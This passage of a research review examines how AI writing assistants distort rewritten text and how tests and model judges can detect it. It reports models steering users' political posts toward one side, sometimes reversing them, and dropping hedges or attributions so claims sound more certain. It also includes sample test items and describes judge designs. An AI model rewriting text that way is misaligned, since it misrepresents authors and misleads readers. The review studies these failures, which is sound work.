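Averaging the changes in position over equal numbers of supportive and opposing posts detects a push in one direction but not general softening. If a model softens both sides equally, moving a supportive post from 0.8 to 0.7 and an opposing one from 0.2 to 0.3, the changes of −0.1 and +0.1 average to zero. If it instead moves the posts from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.2 to 0.3, the average is +0.1.

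Tsirtsis and colleagues found such a push for most combinations of model and topic. Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved Twitter posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism. In a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers report that the models' main tendencies were to favour gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and to push against atheism and the death penalty.

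Some of these changes strengthened the author's view. One person wrote, with some irony, that wanting to improve the world "makes me ugly", and added the hashtag #feminist. Llama 3.1 8B turned this into a proud declaration that advocating for equality made the writer "unapologetically beautiful". The score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

### Posts that changed sides

The main analysis leaves out every rewrite that the classifier placed on the opposite side from the original, because Tsirtsis and colleagues reasoned that people would be unlikely to share a post that contradicted them. That makes sense for estimating what reaches other users, but it removes the worst failures of rewriting. They report these reversals separately, and including them did not change the overall pattern. The table shows how often two of the models reversed a text.

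| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for to against | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | GPT-5.6-luna: for to against | GPT-5.6-luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

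GPT-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model tested, reversed the position of fewer texts than Gemma did on most topics. But it turned about a fifth of the arguments against gun control into posts that the classifier labeled as supporting it, and almost never turned arguments for gun control into posts labeled as opposing it.

The classifier's mistakes probably explain some of these reversals. It misjudged about 18% of the original posts on feminism, for instance. But if it were equally likely to err in both directions, it would not produce figures as lopsided as 0.9% and 18.8%. The researchers also told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, and the scores shifted in the expected directions. This shows that the scores reflect real differences in opinion, but the classifier could still have a constant bias toward one side.

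Some reversals look like misunderstandings. Someone who thought climate change was a hoax wrote sarcastically that ice cracking in summer was "SO ALARMING". Ministral 3 8B rewrote the post as sincere alarm, cited unspecified "new research", and replaced the hashtag #climatechangehoax with #ClimateAction. A reader of the new post would think its author was campaigning for climate action.

### Do models push towards their own opinions?

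To measure the models' own opinions, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked them to complete a statement about each topic beginning "I believe that", and scored the answers on the same scale. The more favourable a model's stated opinion, the more it tended to push users' posts in favour. The correlation was 0.41, which means that stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in the push. The models also resembled each other in both their opinions and their edits, so this correlation is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent.

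Atheism is an exception to the pattern. The models' answers to questions about atheism were favourable, but their edits tended to make posts about it more religious. A model's stated opinion on a topic therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will edit a text about that topic.

The researchers also used a mathematical model to estimate what these edits could do to public opinion. In the model, each person repeatedly averages their initial opinion with the opinions their contacts appear to express, and an AI system alters what the contacts express. In a simple case, the system keeps a share *m* of each opinion and pulls the rest towards a fixed point. If everyone gives their initial opinion the same weight λ and influence is evenly balanced, the final shift in average opinion is

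(1 − λ) / (1 − *m*(1 − λ))

times the average shift from a single edit. With λ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, the shift almost doubles. In simulations on real social networks, with edits estimated from Gemma's rewrites, it grew by up to 8.9 times. Nobody has yet observed this effect on an actual platform.

### Softening or movement in one direction?

If models generally softened positions, both sides would move towards the middle. The reversals among social media posts don't fit this pattern, because on most topics one side changed far more often than the other. But they don't rule out general softening, because softening that affects both sides equally wouldn't show up in the average change in score.

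*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence against general softening. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points, or only a rating of how far the writer agreed. The writers could edit the result until it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI.

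The AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem more extreme by 4.5 points out of 100 and more confident by 7.8 points. Perceived confidence rose most for people whose own paragraphs had sounded unsure, by 18.3 points near the bottom of the range compared with 2.6 near the top. Belem and colleagues found a similar pattern in factual claims.

These averages include paragraphs that a model wrote from a rating alone, so they probably overstate the effect of rewriting. Across 20 qualities that readers rated, from clarity to anger, the average distortion was 10.5 points when the model had only a rating. It fell to 6.0 when the model had to "improve" the writer's full paragraph and 4.8 when it had to "rewrite" it.

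A rewrite that sounds more confident than the original may also be closer to what the author believes, because people sometimes express firm views badly. Writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and about half of the time they said this was because it reflected their opinion better. But most writers did not want AI to make them seem more extreme, and writers edited the AI's text only 23% of the time, so their approval is weak evidence that a rewrite kept their position.

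This study and the one on essays about money may have found different results because the models were given different information. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, if only as a number. In the essay trial, people could ask for text before they had settled on a view, and a balanced essay is a natural answer to an open question. The two results are compatible if models tend to write neutrally when they have no position to express and to emphasise a position when they are given one.

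The evidence that models shift texts in a shared direction on contested political topics is stronger than the evidence that they soften positions in general. It is less clear that they shift texts towards the models' own leanings. They may instead be making posts warmer and less hostile. A post that mocks feminists could lose its argument along with its insults, and a post that mocks religion could come out sounding devout, which would also explain the exception for atheism.

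Softening is still a risk with some models and tasks. Liao and colleagues found that models softened some scientific claims even when asked only to polish the text, and GPT-5 mini weakened the verdict on self-driving cars when asked for a grammar edit. None of these studies tested workplace recommendations like the one about Friday releases. Different models may not favor the same side of that question, so an author who asks for a more diplomatic version probably has more reason to check for a weakened recommendation than a reversed one.

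## Why do models change how firmly a claim is made?

Nobody knows for certain. Models may drop hedges because they shorten texts, follow the learned habits of a genre, or substitute their own beliefs, or because people rewarded confident answers during training. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they would produce different patterns of error. Belem and colleagues tested several of them on their own rewrites. Most of the evidence on the others comes from studies of how models answer questions.

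### Shortening

A model that cuts every word a sentence doesn't grammatically need will cut hedges and attributions. For example, it will shorten "Priya Shah's team suspects the release exhausted the connections" by four words, to "The release exhausted the connections". If this were the whole explanation, shorter rewrites would sound more certain than their sources, but rewrites of the same length would not.

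Belem and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to predict which rewrites of single sentences inflated certainty. Shorter rewrites were more likely to do so (β = −0.96 for the relative change in length). Asking for a news version also made inflation more likely, even after accounting for length, similarity of meaning and the choice of model (β = 0.74). If the regression was logistic, the usual kind for a yes-or-no outcome, asking for a news version roughly doubled the odds of inflation (*e*^0.74 ≈ 2.1).

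The researchers also analyzed just the rewrites that were within one word of the original's length. When writing news, several models still inflated about 45–55% of these. This is no better than in the main test, where the worst models inflated just under 50% of news rewrites of any length. A model can remove doubt without saving any words, for example by replacing "suggests" with "shows".

Shortening therefore contributes to inflation but can't fully explain it, at least in single sentences. It could matter more when a model reduces a whole abstract to one sentence, a case the length analysis did not cover.

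### Habits learned from training text

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, and it picks up how different kinds of writers phrase things. Science journalists often drop hedges from findings, while radiologists have conventional ways of expressing degrees of doubt. A model might follow the conventions of the genre it is writing in, regardless of how certain the source is.

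The wording of the news rewrites fits this explanation. One source sentence said that some studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate when it otherwise would not. Claude Haiku 4.5 began its news version with "Scientists have discovered", Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B with "Researchers have discovered", and Llama 3.3 70B with "Researchers have found". Only GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence". Four models from four companies are unlikely to have produced such similar openings by chance, and nothing in the source sentence requires them.

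However, models also distorted claims when asked only for a plain paraphrase, not a news story. If they were imitating journalists, they would probably change certainty about as often as journalists do. Their news rewrites changed it about two to three times as often as published ones, though that comparison was not controlled.

The instruction not to copy phrases may have caused some of the distortion in plain paraphrases of science. But a substitute for "may" can just as easily be weaker as stronger, so the instruction doesn't explain why some models inflated far more findings than they deflated. The news prompt didn't include this instruction, yet it produced more distortion.

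Belem and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the subject may matter too. A model may have seen a published finding, or one like it, during pretraining and fall back on the wording it remembers. It can't do that with an observation about one patient's chest, which might explain why the models distorted radiology sentences less often than scientific findings. Nobody has tested this, and differences between the prompts could also explain the gap. The number of hedges in the sources doesn't explain it, because the radiology texts had more hedges and similar markers to lose (4.84 per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings).

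### Random choice of words

A model gives every possible next word a probability, and a chatbot normally picks at random among the likelier ones. Belem and colleagues used a common version of this method, drawing from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to 90%. An unlucky draw could replace "suggests" with "proves". If random draws caused the distortion, it should mostly disappear under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely word.

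Reducing randomness increased the distortion by 9–20%, depending on the model, and most of the extra changes were inflation. This is surprising because earlier studies found that less randomness reduced other kinds of distortion.

Suppose a model paraphrasing "suggests" gives "shows" a probability of 60% and "indicates" 40%. If it samples from these probabilities, it inflates the claim in 60% of its attempts, but greedy decoding always picks the most probable word and so inflates it every time. If "indicates" were more probable, greedy decoding would remove the errors instead. The overall increase in inflated claims under greedy decoding therefore suggests that the more assertive wording was often the most probable.

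### The model's own beliefs

A model might strengthen claims it agrees with and weaken those it doubts. To test this, Belem and colleagues asked models about each scientific finding and combined their answers into a score for how strongly they supported or opposed it. They then compared the scores with the changes in certainty, using Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, this takes every possible pair of findings and calculates

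τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

A pair of findings agrees if the one the model believed more strongly also had the larger rise in certainty. If beliefs drove the changes, τ would be clearly positive. It was about −0.1, so roughly 45% of pairs agreed and 55% disagreed.

This is fairly strong evidence against belief as the main cause, though the test could have missed a weaker effect. The sources were all published findings, so the models may have believed most of them, which would leave little variation to measure. A model's answer about a claim also may not reflect what influences its rewriting. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a moderate correlation between models' stated opinions and their edits on contested political topics, where beliefs vary more, but they measured which side a text took, not how certain it sounded.

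The radiology results support the same conclusion as the belief test. A model has no prior belief about whether a particular patient has fluid around the lungs, but the models still made such claims firmer.

### Training on human preferences

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it a useful assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores each new answer. The developers then train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. If people prefer answers without hedges, the language model may learn to leave hedges out, and could also remove them from text it rewrites.

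In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared how often models from 2023 expressed certainty and uncertainty when answering questions. Versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) expressed uncertainty more often, while the versions with RLHF expressed certainty more often. A GPT-3 version trained on examples of good answers, but without RLHF, still favoured uncertainty, which suggests that RLHF caused the change.

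The researchers then tested a publicly available reward model on different ways of answering "What is the capital of X?" They also searched four datasets of human choices used to train it.

| Wording | Average reward score | Share of chosen texts containing it | Share of rejected texts containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement ("It's …") | 4.03 | – | – |
| Expression of certainty ("I'm certain it's …") | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
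| Expression of uncertainty ("I think it's …") | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

The people were slightly biased against uncertainty, but they also favoured plain statements over emphatic ones. If the same preference affects rewriting, models should delete "suspects" more readily than they add "definitely". Either change may affect readers in much the same way, because participants in another of the study's experiments were willing to rely on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

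The preference for unhedged answers is also reasonable for many questions. When a fact is well known, "Paris" is a better answer than "I think it's Paris". In a rewrite, though, the hedge is part of the source's claim, so rewarding its removal would reward an error.

Newer reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one from the earlier study. Most of the others were near the top of a leading benchmark. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to a wrong answer, all five models preferred the version without it. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

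A biased reward model doesn't always make a language model more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with one of those five reward models, and its average stated confidence did not rise. This is only partly reassuring, because the model had already been trained as an assistant, which could have raised its confidence beforehand.

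Confidence did rise when the researchers also penalised long answers. Under the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), and stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, even though accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a penalty on length discourages hedging. If so, shortening and preference training could together teach a model to save words by leaving out doubts.

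Other evidence suggests that models don't avoid hedges in general. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) reports that "performed" hesitation markers were about twice as dense in text written by models as in text by human experts or non-experts. The paper distinguishes these from markers of genuine uncertainty. The full GPT-5.4 also made news rewrites too cautious more often than too confident. Models may therefore add their own cautious phrases while deleting the source's, and companies may train for caution in different ways.

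These three studies of training show that preference training can favour confident answers. None of them tested models on rewriting a text while keeping its meaning, so they don't show that preference training causes certainty inflation in rewrites.

### Can models tell belief from fact?

A model that confused "suspects" with "knows" would struggle to preserve the difference. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun et al., 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test of how models handle belief, knowledge and fact. Some of its prompts have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always "yes", but models answered "no" more often when X was false.

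In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated this part of the test with ten open models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", the models were instead right 14 points more often when the claim was false.

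That reversal makes sense if the models were checking the claim when they should have been reporting the user's attitude to it. A model that checks the facts will confirm that the user doubts a false claim, because the claim should be doubted. The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. On false claims, they answered correctly in 25.1% of cases where their reasoning mainly checked the facts, compared with 75.8% of other cases.

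Telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". So the models could usually report a false belief, but they often misunderstood the question. The larger models' accuracy on false claims stayed fairly high at every tested level of user confidence up to 80%, but dropped by 18–48 points when the user claimed to be 100% confident.

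If the same confusion occurred in rewriting, a model given "Priya Shah's team suspects the release" would consider whether the release was to blame, and would tend to strengthen claims it believed and weaken those it doubted. Belem and colleagues found no such pattern in their belief test, so this confusion is probably not the main cause of inflation.

Models also respond to hedges when they check facts, though not consistently. In *On Fact and Frequency*, Van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) took false claims about climate change that three older models had correctly labelled false, and reworded them to express uncertainty. The models changed the label in about 25% of cases overall, but in about half when the new wording took the form "It is believed that…". Changing the label can be correct, because "some people believe the earth is flat" is true even though the earth is round. A model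 that still calls such a sentence false may be checking only the content of the belief.

Models also have difficulty with words such as "probably" and "might". In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from statements containing such words. If Savir is probably going to be at the party, it follows that he might be there, but not that he is certain to be. A model that infers he is certain to be there makes the same mistake as a rewriter who deletes "probably".

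The researchers measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose answer was yes and questions whose answer was no, and used the lower figure as its score. Only nine of the 29 models scored above chance. Most models tended to answer yes, or to answer no, whatever the question, so the low scores of the other 20 don't show that they failed to understand "probably". Accuracy could also differ by up to 64 points between two negative phrasings of the same question. The test shows that models reason unreliably about these words, but much of the difficulty may come from the form of the questions.

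A less direct test gives a better impression of what models notice. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models of at most 30 billion parameters false statements in 19 kinds of wording, then asked about the facts. "The capital of France might be London" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were among the less persuasive kinds, while appeals to authority, such as "According to the World Factbook", were among the more persuasive. These models therefore responded to both how firmly someone made a claim and who made it.

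Noticing a hedge is easier than choosing the right one. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) used short, controlled stories to test whether models could produce expressions that matched the evidence, and found their performance limited and easily disrupted. Rewriting is closer to this task than to noticing hedges, although a rewriter could simply keep the right expression from the source.

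### What remains untested

The evidence counts most strongly against random word choice as an explanation, because removing the randomness made inflation worse. The model's prior belief also seems unlikely to be a general cause, and shortening explains only part of the effect. Genre habits are a well-supported explanation in news rewriting, but nobody has traced them to particular training text, and they don't readily explain the changes in plain paraphrases.

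The role of preference training in rewriting is untested, although the experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give the same rewriting tasks to versions of one model from before and after each stage of training. Du and colleagues have already made this kind of comparison on their own task, using versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 with and without training to follow instructions. If the earlier versions kept the source's hedges and the later ones dropped them, the later training would be the cause. If both dropped them at similar rates, pretraining would be the more likely cause. Models that haven't been trained to follow instructions do so poorly, so researchers would have to show them example rewrites and make sure the examples didn't teach them to keep or drop hedges.

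No study here tested whether the models that reason worst about "probably" or "believe" also distort certainty most when they rewrite. Testing the same models on both tasks would show whether the errors occur because models misunderstand hedges or because they fail to keep hedges they understand.

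## How can a test tell whether a rewrite kept the certainty and the source?

Experiments on the causes of distortion need a reliable way to detect it. A test should start from texts whose epistemic stance the tester already knows, then check who holds each claim in the rewrite, how firmly they hold it, and what status the claim has. This is better than relying on a single similarity score, because a rewrite can share nearly every word with the original and still name the wrong person or drop the only hedge.

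### Source texts with an answer key

The tester first writes or collects short texts and records each claim's holder, firmness and status. Invented texts are easier to label because the writer knows the intended meaning, and no model can have seen them during pretraining. Real texts are messier but show whether the results carry over to ordinary writing, so a test benefits from including both.

The tester then makes matched versions of each text, which differ in one part of one claim. Here is a set based on the incident note:

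| Version | Text | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Priya Shah's team suspects the release exhausted the database connections. This is not confirmed. | – |
| Firmer | Priya Shah's team is certain the release exhausted the database connections. This is not confirmed. | Firmness |
| Other holder | The hosting team suspects the release exhausted the database connections. This is not confirmed. | Holder |
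| Confirmed | Priya Shah's team suspected the release exhausted the database connections. The logs have now confirmed this. | Status |

(The last version needs the past tense, since people stop suspecting something once the logs confirm it.)

A tester can catch a model ignoring the stance by giving it matched versions of a claim that differ only in how certain the source is. If the model rewrites both "Priya Shah's team suspects" and "Priya Shah's team is certain" as "Priya Shah's team thinks", at least one rewrite must be wrong. The tester doesn't have to decide how certain "thinks" sounds to know this.

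Belem and colleagues built similar sets from 400 scientific findings, but used them to test judges instead of rewriters. They had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro edit each finding to sound more certain, less certain or equally certain, usually by changing only a few words. Three of the researchers checked 150 of the pairs by hand. Such checks matter because models also make mistakes when they edit. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), Truong, Verspoor and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to negate a sentence in which the Red Cross reported 400 deaths and Mexican officials disputed the figure. It wrote "400 were not dead", which removed the Red Cross, the Mexican officials and the dispute.

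The test also needs firm claims, such as "Checkout failed for 43 minutes" and "I am convinced we should stop Friday releases". Otherwise, a model could pass by hedging everything. The scoring rule that Hasan and colleagues used for yes-or-no questions prevents this by setting a model's score to its accuracy on whichever kind of item it handles worse. Suppose a test contains 80 tentative claims and 20 firm ones, and a model makes all 100 tentative. It gets 80% of the claims right overall but none of the firm ones, so its score is 0%.

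### Requests for several audiences

The requests should resemble what people type, such as "Rewrite this for our customers" or "Make this shorter for the executives". Most users don't mention certainty, so the requests in the basic test shouldn't either. The test should cover several audiences because a model may distort claims more in some styles than in others, as the higher rates of distortion in news rewriting suggest. An instruction to avoid the source's wording would force the model to replace "suspects", so it belongs in a separate test.

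The tester should start a new conversation for each request, or the model may copy the answer it gave to an earlier version. The tester should also repeat each request a few times, since models choose words partly at random, and record the model's version and settings.

### Matching claims before scoring them

A rewrite may merge two claims, move one to the end or leave one out, so the tester has to look for each original claim's counterpart in the rewrite before comparing certainty. For long texts, a program can suggest possible matches.

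*Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) compared embeddings with an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence must be true if another is, for finding the source sentence behind each sentence of a summary. Analysts who checked 30 summary sentences judged the embedding matches better, and matches improved when the program offered three candidates instead of one. The study was small and used older models, but the result makes sense. A source doesn't entail an inflated version of its claim, so an entailment model may fail to match the claims that a test of rewrites needs to find. Embeddings are less sensitive to hedges, which makes them useful for matching claims but poor at measuring certainty.

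The tester can then score each matched claim. Suppose a model rewrites the full incident note for executives as "The release probably exhausted our database connections, although this is not confirmed. It may be worth stopping Friday releases." The score sheet would look like this:

| Claim in the note | Holder | Firmness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout failed for 43 minutes | Claim omitted | Claim omitted | Claim omitted |
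| The release exhausted the connections | Lost: now the writer's own view | Roughly kept: "suspects" became "probably" | Changed: still unconfirmed, but no longer disputed |
| We should stop Friday releases | Kept | Lowered: "convinced" became "may be worth" | Nothing to confirm |

Dropping the vendor's objection counts as a changed status because the rewrite still contains the disputed claim. If the rewrite had also left out the disputed explanation, the claim would count as omitted. Before scoring firmness, the tester should also check that both versions make the same claim. If "after the release" has become "because of the release", the score would compare two different claims.

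Park and colleagues instructed their judges to distinguish omitted claims from altered ones. The judges were to count a lost attribution only if the claim itself remained, and a weakened causal link only if the retelling still mentioned both events.

An error rate that combines omissions with alterations can be almost meaningless. Of the conversation summaries that Ramnath and colleagues studied, 73.4% left out some detail and 29.7% skipped at least one whole turn, while 20.8% presented a speaker's claim as fact. A combined rate would mostly reflect the omissions, which are expected because summaries are shorter than conversations.

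The test should still report omissions as a separate rate, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by leaving out every uncertain claim. Matched versions can also show whether a model drops a claim because it is uncertain. If the model keeps the explanation of the outage when the team is certain but drops it when the team only suspects it, readers will see only the claims that people were sure of.

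### What simpler measures miss

A bad rewrite of the incident note can score well on each of the common measures of similarity or accuracy, though using an existing measure would take less work than creating a new one.

| Measure | What it checks | A bad rewrite it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | How many words or phrases the texts share | Priya Shah's team knows the release exhausted the database connections. |
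| Embedding similarity | How close the texts' embeddings are | There is no doubt that the release exhausted the database connections. |
| Entailment | Whether the rewrite must be true if the source is | Priya Shah's team suspects the release, but this is not confirmed. |
| Hedge count | How many words such as "may" and "suspects" each text contains | The database vendor suspects the release exhausted the connections. This is not confirmed. |

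**Word overlap.** Changing "suspects" to "knows" in "Priya Shah's team suspects the release exhausted the database connections" keeps nine of the ten words. A faithful rewrite, "Shah's group suspects that our update used up all the database connections", keeps only five. A measure of overlap would therefore give the wrong rewrite the higher score. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) reports a similar failure. Scores from ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap, hardly fell when the researchers replaced a few words in each sentence of a summary to make it false.

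**Embedding similarity** is usually the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Truong and colleagues used a popular embedding model to compare several sentences with "Global warming is real". The opposite claim, "Global warming is a hoax", scored 0.81, while "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which makes the same claim with more certainty, scored 0.78.

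They then trained the model to separate a sentence from its negation, and the score for the hoax sentence fell to 0.39. But the training also taught the model to place "I will go to school" close to "I will probably go to school". That is reasonable for distinguishing affirmation from denial, but it would make the model worse at detecting lost hedges. In Belem and colleagues' matched sets, the median similarity was close to 1 even though the edits were meant to change certainty.

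An entailment check should in principle catch a deleted "suspects", but models can make mistakes when judging entailment. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) tested what models inferred from claims placed under non-factive verbs such as "believe". These verbs should cancel the inference, but GPT-3.5 said more often that a conclusion followed when one was present. GPT-4 did better but still made the error frequently. These models are old, but the poor results that Hasan and colleagues found for "probably" and "might" in 2026 suggest that testers still shouldn't assume a model can do this reliably.

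Even a perfect entailment check would miss some errors. "Checkout failed" entails "checkout may have failed", so certainty deflation can pass. The example in the table omits the vendor's objection but passes because everything in it follows from the note. Entailment checks can also penalise faithful rewrites. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) found that two entailment-based measures scored summaries differently after changes that preserved their meaning.

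Counting hedges can miss a change of source. The example in the table has as many hedges as the original but credits the suspicion to the wrong party. A count can also miss doubt expressed without the usual words. Truong and colleagues cite "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which contains no hedge from the standard lists. A count would also miss the doubt if the incident note said "The cause is still an open question".

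These measures can still help find rewrites that need a closer look. Counts made by fixed rules also stay comparable over time, while a score from a model judge may change when the judge does.

### A model judge that compares two texts

Belem and colleagues first tried classifiers from earlier research that rate the certainty of a single text. These worked fairly well when a rewrite was less certain than the original but poorly when it was more certain. One classifier rated a finding that began "These findings suggested" as certain with a probability of 0.997. Changing "suggested" to "strongly support" raised this only to 0.999, because the score was already close to the maximum of 1. Similarly, when they asked GPT-5.4 nano to rate single texts from 0 to 1, it often gave both versions the same score.

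They got better results by showing a judge both texts at once. The GPT-5.4 mini judge behind their distortion rates works as follows:

1. The judge sees the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is which.
2. It reasons about the signs of certainty in each text, then says which presents its main finding more confidently. The five options are clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B and clearly B.
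3. The researchers swap the texts and ask again.
4. If both answers favour the same text but differ in strength, the weaker answer counts. If they favour different texts, the result is a tie.

The second round is needed because the order of the texts affects the judge's answers. The judge tended to reason more thoroughly about the second text and sometimes identified hedges there that it had missed when the same text came first. The answers from the two rounds conflicted for 7.3–12.6% of science paraphrases and 10.1–18.1% of news rewrites, depending on which model wrote them.

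To check whether these conflicts were really ties, the researchers asked a stronger model, GPT-5.1, to review both lines of reasoning. It called half of them ties, couldn't settle another third, and found lower certainty in 11.3% and higher certainty in 4.2%. Counting every conflict as a tie therefore probably hides some real changes, but not many. If 15% of news rewrites produce conflicting answers, and 11.3% of those really lower the certainty, the rule misses the drop in about 1.7% of news rewrites.

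An early version of the judge, with only three options, was tested on samples of 100 pairs from the matched sets. It detected 99 of the reductions in certainty and 91 of the increases, but was less reliable when nothing had changed. Of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it called 62 ties, gave inconsistent answers for 25 and reported a change in 13. Asking it to reason first had improved its detection of real changes but raised the number of false alarms from four to 13. A test of a judge should therefore include unchanged pairs, because without them a judge that reports changes everywhere would look accurate.

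This judge measures only firmness. It could reasonably rate "Priya Shah's team suspects the release" and "The release may be the cause" as equally certain, although the second omits the attribution. Attribution and confirmation need separate questions, such as "According to each text, who believes this?" and "Does each text say whether anyone has confirmed it?" Specific questions also seem to work better than a general one about meaning. All four judges tested by Ramnath and colleagues performed close to chance at detecting the broad category "changed meaning", which includes exaggeration. GPT-5 was much better at recognising when a summary presented a speaker's statement as fact. Some of the gap may exist because the human annotators applied a fairly strict standard for changed meaning.

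### Does the judge agree with people?

To validate the final judge, Belem and colleagues recruited 138 people and excluded nine for reasons such as failing an attention check. The remaining 129 each compared 20 pairs of scientific texts, drawn from a set of 240, on the same five-point scale. They didn't know which text a model had written.

People often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's α of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers therefore compared each person's ratings with the average of the others' ratings. On average, a person's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with this consensus, and the judge's had a correlation of 0.47.

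These correlations are values of Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, they mean the judge would rank any two of the comparisons in the same order as the consensus about 74% of the time, and the average person would do so about 67% of the time. The judge also outperformed the strongest earlier classifier by 0.16 in τ (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.25).

This supports using the judge in place of one typical rater, but that is a modest standard, and the judge can still be wrong about individual pairs. In one radiology report, fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and a model rewrote this to say it is difficult to determine whether there is fluid. The judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain, though both versions leave the question open. The validation covered only scientific sentences, so someone testing incident notes should have people rate a sample of those too.

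For judges that score single texts, *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an easier check. The researchers inserted expressions such as "likely" and "almost certain" into short factual answers and compared the judge's scores with people's survey ratings of those expressions. A judge that rates "likely" as more certain than "almost certain" isn't reliable enough to score rewrites.

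### What low agreement means

People disagree about certainty most when the differences are small, so an α of 0.25 doesn't mean that certainty is purely a matter of taste. When three of the researchers labelled the matched pairs, their agreement (Fleiss' κ) was about 0.74 for pairs edited to change certainty but only 0.22 for pairs meant to be equal. Fleiss' κ tends to be low when most items have the same correct answer. A tester can expect people to agree that "suspects" differs in certainty from "has proved", but not that "suspects" differs from "believes".

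One person's ratings are a poor standard for checking a test. It is better to average several people's ratings and to report clear changes separately from slight ones. Averages over many rewrites are also more trustworthy than a verdict on any one of them because random mistakes partly cancel out, though collecting more rewrites doesn't remove a bias that the mistakes share.

Koupaee and colleagues point out that careful raters may disagree about a summary because it has two reasonable readings, one faithful to the source and one not. They recommend identifying ambiguous summaries before scoring faithfulness. In a rewriting test, though, an ambiguous rewrite can itself be a failure if the source was clear.

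Park and colleagues go further and argue against combining the verdicts at all. They labelled 50 disputed cases themselves, and eight had no majority answer. They published each judge's verdicts separately and recommend reporting how well a new system agrees with each judge. This makes sense for difficult cases about responsibility, but a company choosing between two models still needs a summary figure. It can publish the average along with the range across judges.

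### Judges that dislike hedges

Asking a model which of two rewrites is better is risky because model judges can penalise hedged wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges, which were given reference answers, by adding hedges to answers without changing whether they were right. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers without hedges but 47.8% with them. For the larger Llama 3 70B, the figure fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges based their verdicts on whether the answers were correct, regardless of the hedges.

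*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found the same preference when models scored job interviews. They gave hedged answers an average of 2.610 and confident ones 3.276. A judge with this preference might choose "The release exhausted the connections" over the rewrite of the incident note that keeps "suspects", rewarding the error the test should catch.

Broad questions about quality can mislead in other ways. In *Information Satisfaction* (2026), one model judge gave summaries higher marks for fluency and informativeness after the researchers adapted them to a different audience. Belem and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking about certainty directly. The judge has to notice the hedge to answer, but doesn't have to decide whether hedging is good.

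Using a judge from a different company than the model under test also helps, since models may rate their own writing too highly. Belem and colleagues used a GPT model to judge other GPT models, but an older classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order, which makes this bias a less likely explanation for the scores.

### An example with 100 rewrites

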